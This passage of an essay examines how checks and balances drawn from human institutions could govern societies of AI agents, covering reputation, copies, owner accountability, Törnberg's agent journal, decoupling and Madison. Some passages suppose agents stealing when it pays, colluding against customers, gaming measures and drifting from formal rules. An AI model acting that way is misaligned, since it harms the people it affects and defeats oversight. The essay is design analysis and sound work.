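Now suppose the agent's record improves until customers trust it with $6,000 at a time, while the expected profit from honesty rises only to $6,500. Stealing now brings in $6,950. A better reputation increases both what the agent would lose by stealing and what it could steal, and the second increase can be larger. Honesty would become more profitable again if the agent had to put down a deposit of more than $450 and forfeit it for stealing. But deposits also make honest work more expensive, and Gatta and colleagues warn that they can affect how much effort an honest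 agent makes.

Copying raises the question of who the copy is, which seldom comes up in human law. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulation that applied three sets of rules to the same copied planning skill. In an ordinary market, the copy entered as a new supplier that owned the skill, owed the work and received the payment. Under another set of rules, it counted as a successor to the original provider. The copy did the same work under all three. The simulation shows that software can carry out such rules, but it did not test which are better.

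Treating a copy as a successor would make punishment harder to escape. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses permanent records of which agent created which, so that new agents inherit their creators' reputations. A punished agent that wanted a clean start for its "child" would have to find another organisation willing to vouch for the child and share the blame for any harm it caused. But a harmless agent may suffer for something its predecessor did. Most legal systems reject inherited guilt for people, but it is easier to defend for a copy that is likely to act as its predecessor did.

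Owners can create new agents much more easily than they can replace themselves, so it is usually better to hold the owner responsible. Törnberg recommends grounding accountability in identifiable people or organisations. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) does this by linking every agent to a human owner who receives its rewards and penalties. This works only if someone verifies who the owners are, which removes some of the openness that makes such markets attractive.

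Human institutions assume that an appeal can be heard before most of the damage is done, but agents can act too fast for that. An agent making 200 payments an hour would make 9,600 in the two days a panel might need to hear a case. Letting the agent continue during that time could result in thousands of wrong payments, while suspending it would delay thousands of legitimate ones if the panel later clears it. Courts handle similar cases with temporary orders, and a firm can do the same by letting the agent continue with payments the bank can reverse and holding the rest. A program can issue the order immediately and leave the final ruling to people.

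### What software makes easier

Some rules that depend on trust among people can be built into software. When a judge tells jurors to ignore something they have heard, the judge has to trust them to do it, because they cannot forget it. With an agent, a designer can withhold the information altogether, as Waites tried to do by keeping the source documents from the Critic.

Investigators can also run an agent again from a recorded point with one detail changed. They could give the approving agent the $18,000 licence request again, this time with the manager's $5,000 limit at the top, to test whether the layout of the request had mattered. A human employee given the same test would remember the first request. But Jing found that models often give different rulings on the same case, so an investigator should compare many runs with each layout. A replay also cannot restore outside information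 that has since changed, such as a supplier's web page.

The greatest advantage of using agents is for research. Human societies differ in their people, wealth and history as well as their rules, so it is hard to know what a rule contributed. The audit experiments in Gujarat and Indonesia needed hundreds of factories or villages. Törnberg points out that researchers using agents can keep the models, tasks and resources nearly constant and change only the rules. They can also test combinations of rules, such as the 128 arrangements of seven rules that can each be on or off. It is practical to run agents ten times under each arrangement, or 1,280 runs in all, which would be impossible with countries.

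Such tests have already shown that one human result carries over only partly. Ruan and Zhang describe experiments by Ostrom's group in which people shared a limited resource. They achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they could not communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and punish one another under rules they had set themselves. In a 2025 replication with language-model agents, the agents achieved 100% when sanctions backed their agreements, but failed to cooperate when they could only communicate.

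### Seven principles and a journal for agents

Törnberg draws his seven design principles from research on shared resources, how groups acquire knowledge and how organisations work. He illustrates them with scientific publishing, where agents can now write papers much faster than people can review them. He also discusses how each principle could fail, though for the separation of tasks and independent judgement he mostly raises this as an open question.

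| Principle | How a journal for agents could apply it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in return for benefits | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Reviews may be superficial, operators may trade favours, and newcomers may struggle to enter |
| Authority that others can contest | Editors earn their role through good decisions, and authors can appeal | Editors may play safe or game the measure, power may concentrate, and appeals may repeat the original bias |
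| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound; a separate process decides how much attention it deserves | Separation may make coordination harder |
| Independent and varied judgement | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their views before seeing others' | Independence limits the sharing of information, which can also help discovery |
| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for replications and challenges after publication | Constant challenges may create noise or serve as a tactic |
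| Human direction | People set research goals and agents choose the methods | Agents may pursue the measurable goal and miss unexpected discoveries |
| Learning and adaptation | People compare different rules and revise them | Rules that work alone may fail in combination, and agents may develop habits that defeat them |

The review requirement shows how a rule can work even when agents act quickly. If each paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, charging three credits per submission keeps the number of reviews in line with the number of papers, however quickly agents write them. This doesn't make the reviews independent, because most of the reviewing agents may run on the same model.

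Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal that applies the first five principles. Research agents use it through a software interface. It publishes machine-readable rules with numbered versions, keeps a public log of activities and decisions, and records which model contributed to each paper. The people or organisations that operate the agents keep a persistent identity and are accountable for what their agents do.

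So far, MoltJournal shows only that someone can turn the principles into working software. Törnberg's November 2026 paper reports no data from the journal, not even how many papers or reviews it has received. The journal also has only one set of rules, so even good results would not show which rule caused them. A real test would need at least two versions of it, with different rules but similar agents. Törnberg suggests submitting papers with known errors, and researchers could count how many of the errors each version catches. The researchers should be independent of the journal, since Törnberg designed and runs it.

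### When practice drifts from the rules

A test could also show whether a check has any effect. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures improve the work. A hospital or school with the expected departments and procedures looks legitimate, which brings it money and support. When those procedures get in the way, the organisation keeps them on paper but works differently, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*.

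A firm might install an approving agent because its customers, insurers or regulators expect one. If the agent delays too many payments, managers may raise its threshold until it blocks almost none, while still telling customers that an independent agent reviews every payment. The firm can do this without lying, for example by reporting that the agent reviewed 100,000 payments and omitting that it stopped only two.

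People can still decouple a program from the work by adding exceptions, widening permissions or sending urgent payments through another system, although software seems to leave less room for this because a program applies its rules every time. Agents can decouple the two as well, and Törnberg cites the July incident as an example of informal practices taking over from formal arrangements.

Meyer and Rowan also explain why firms may avoid looking for this. Inspection can expose failures that damage an organisation's standing, so organisations tend to turn it into a ceremony. If a firm planted 100 frauds and its approver caught 40, disclosing the result would be embarrassing. Not running the test is safer for the firm's reputation, so outsiders need a right to run it. The risk of ceremonial inspection is greatest where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers can tell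 whether a car works but have more trouble telling whether a school has taught well. By the same reasoning, an agent's check of bank details is less likely to become ceremonial than an agent's rating of research quality.

According to Meyer and Rowan, staff often keep an organisation running through informal arrangements that its rules don't allow. For example, a clerk who knows that a supplier has changed its name may correct a form that a program would reject. A firm that removes all such discretion will find out how many of its rules worked only because people bent them. Before handing the work to agents, it can ask staff which rules they regularly work around and fix those.

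### Whom the checks protect

Constitutional checks protect the governed from their rulers. Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be made to control itself. He called the primary control the government's dependence on the people, who can vote its leaders out. He considered the division of powers an additional precaution.

Checks among agents mostly protect people outside the group, such as a supplier waiting for payment, a customer paying a high price or a tenant in a badly heated flat. These people have no vote in the system. Even a fair vote among all the agents does not by itself make a decision legitimate, because the agents do not have to live with the result. Their votes may still be useful for gathering information.

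Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent answers to its human owner and most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will act in line with human intentions. This does not follow, since sellers' agents that stop competing serve their owners at the customers' expense. An owner's authority over an agent and its budget does not extend to everyone the agent affects.

Madison saw a similar danger in a majority's power over a minority. One solution was an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this unsafe because the ruler might side with the majority or turn against everyone. He preferred a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form.

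A society of AI agents should rely largely on an authority outside the group, because the people the agents should serve are outside it. Madison distrusted such an authority and preferred to rely on many competing interests within society. But an owner can create a thousand agents in an afternoon, so having many agents does not guarantee many interests. Madison's warning also applies to the people who hold the outside authority. A company that controls its agents completely can still use them against the public, so it must answer to courts, regulators and the people its agents affect.

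Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a broader system of checks and balances among four actors in society: people, the state, businesses and some advanced AI systems. They include AI because of the power such systems exercise, and their proposal does not depend on AI having rights or consciousness. It helps explain why rules written for ordinary products may miss AI's effects on public debate or on the balance of power. But each actor's place in the balance needs a different justification. People have interests that deserve protection, while states and businesses have powers that others granted them and can limit. An AI system that blocks a government decision needs the backing of a legitimate human authority, such as a law or a court.

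Research cannot supply that authority. Törnberg notes that experiments can measure how well agents keep to a set of goals but cannot determine whether the goals are legitimate. If researchers found that one arrangement of agents produced 20% more scientific discoveries, people would still have to decide which discoveries were worth pursuing and what risks to accept.

### How far the analogy can be trusted

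The best argument for borrowing from human institutions is that some theories of how they work rest on few assumptions about human nature. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on a theory by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, which requires only that participants pursue their own goals. An institution such as a court or a village meeting announces which acts are wrong. When enough participants punish offenders, for instance by refusing to trade with them, others expect the same treatment and avoid those acts. The announcements must be clear, stable and general enough for everyone to punish the same acts. The theory does not require a conscience or a fear of prison, so it could in principle apply to AI agents.

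The essay recognises that such an order needs participants who punish wrongs done to others, a behaviour it says sets humans apart from other mammals. The experiment by Ozer and colleagues showed that agents do not do this reliably. A designer could instruct agents to report violations or refuse to deal with violators, or could let software impose the penalty. The essay also calls for institutions that agents can read and that work at their speed, which would help agents punish the same acts.

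A more serious objection is that agents lack a stable nature for institutions to rely on. Madison could assume that the next generation of officials would be about as ambitious as his own. In Ozer's experiment, whether agents reported cheating depended mainly on the model, so a firm that changed its model supplier could turn a group that reports it into one that stays silent. Human institutions also rest on unwritten habits, and according to the essay, even formal law depends on police, judges and presidents choosing to follow it.

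This objection is strongest against mechanisms that influence what agents choose to do, such as reputation, penalties and the duty to report. It is weaker against guards and other mechanisms that limit what agents can do. These limits need retesting mainly when agents become more capable or gain new tools.
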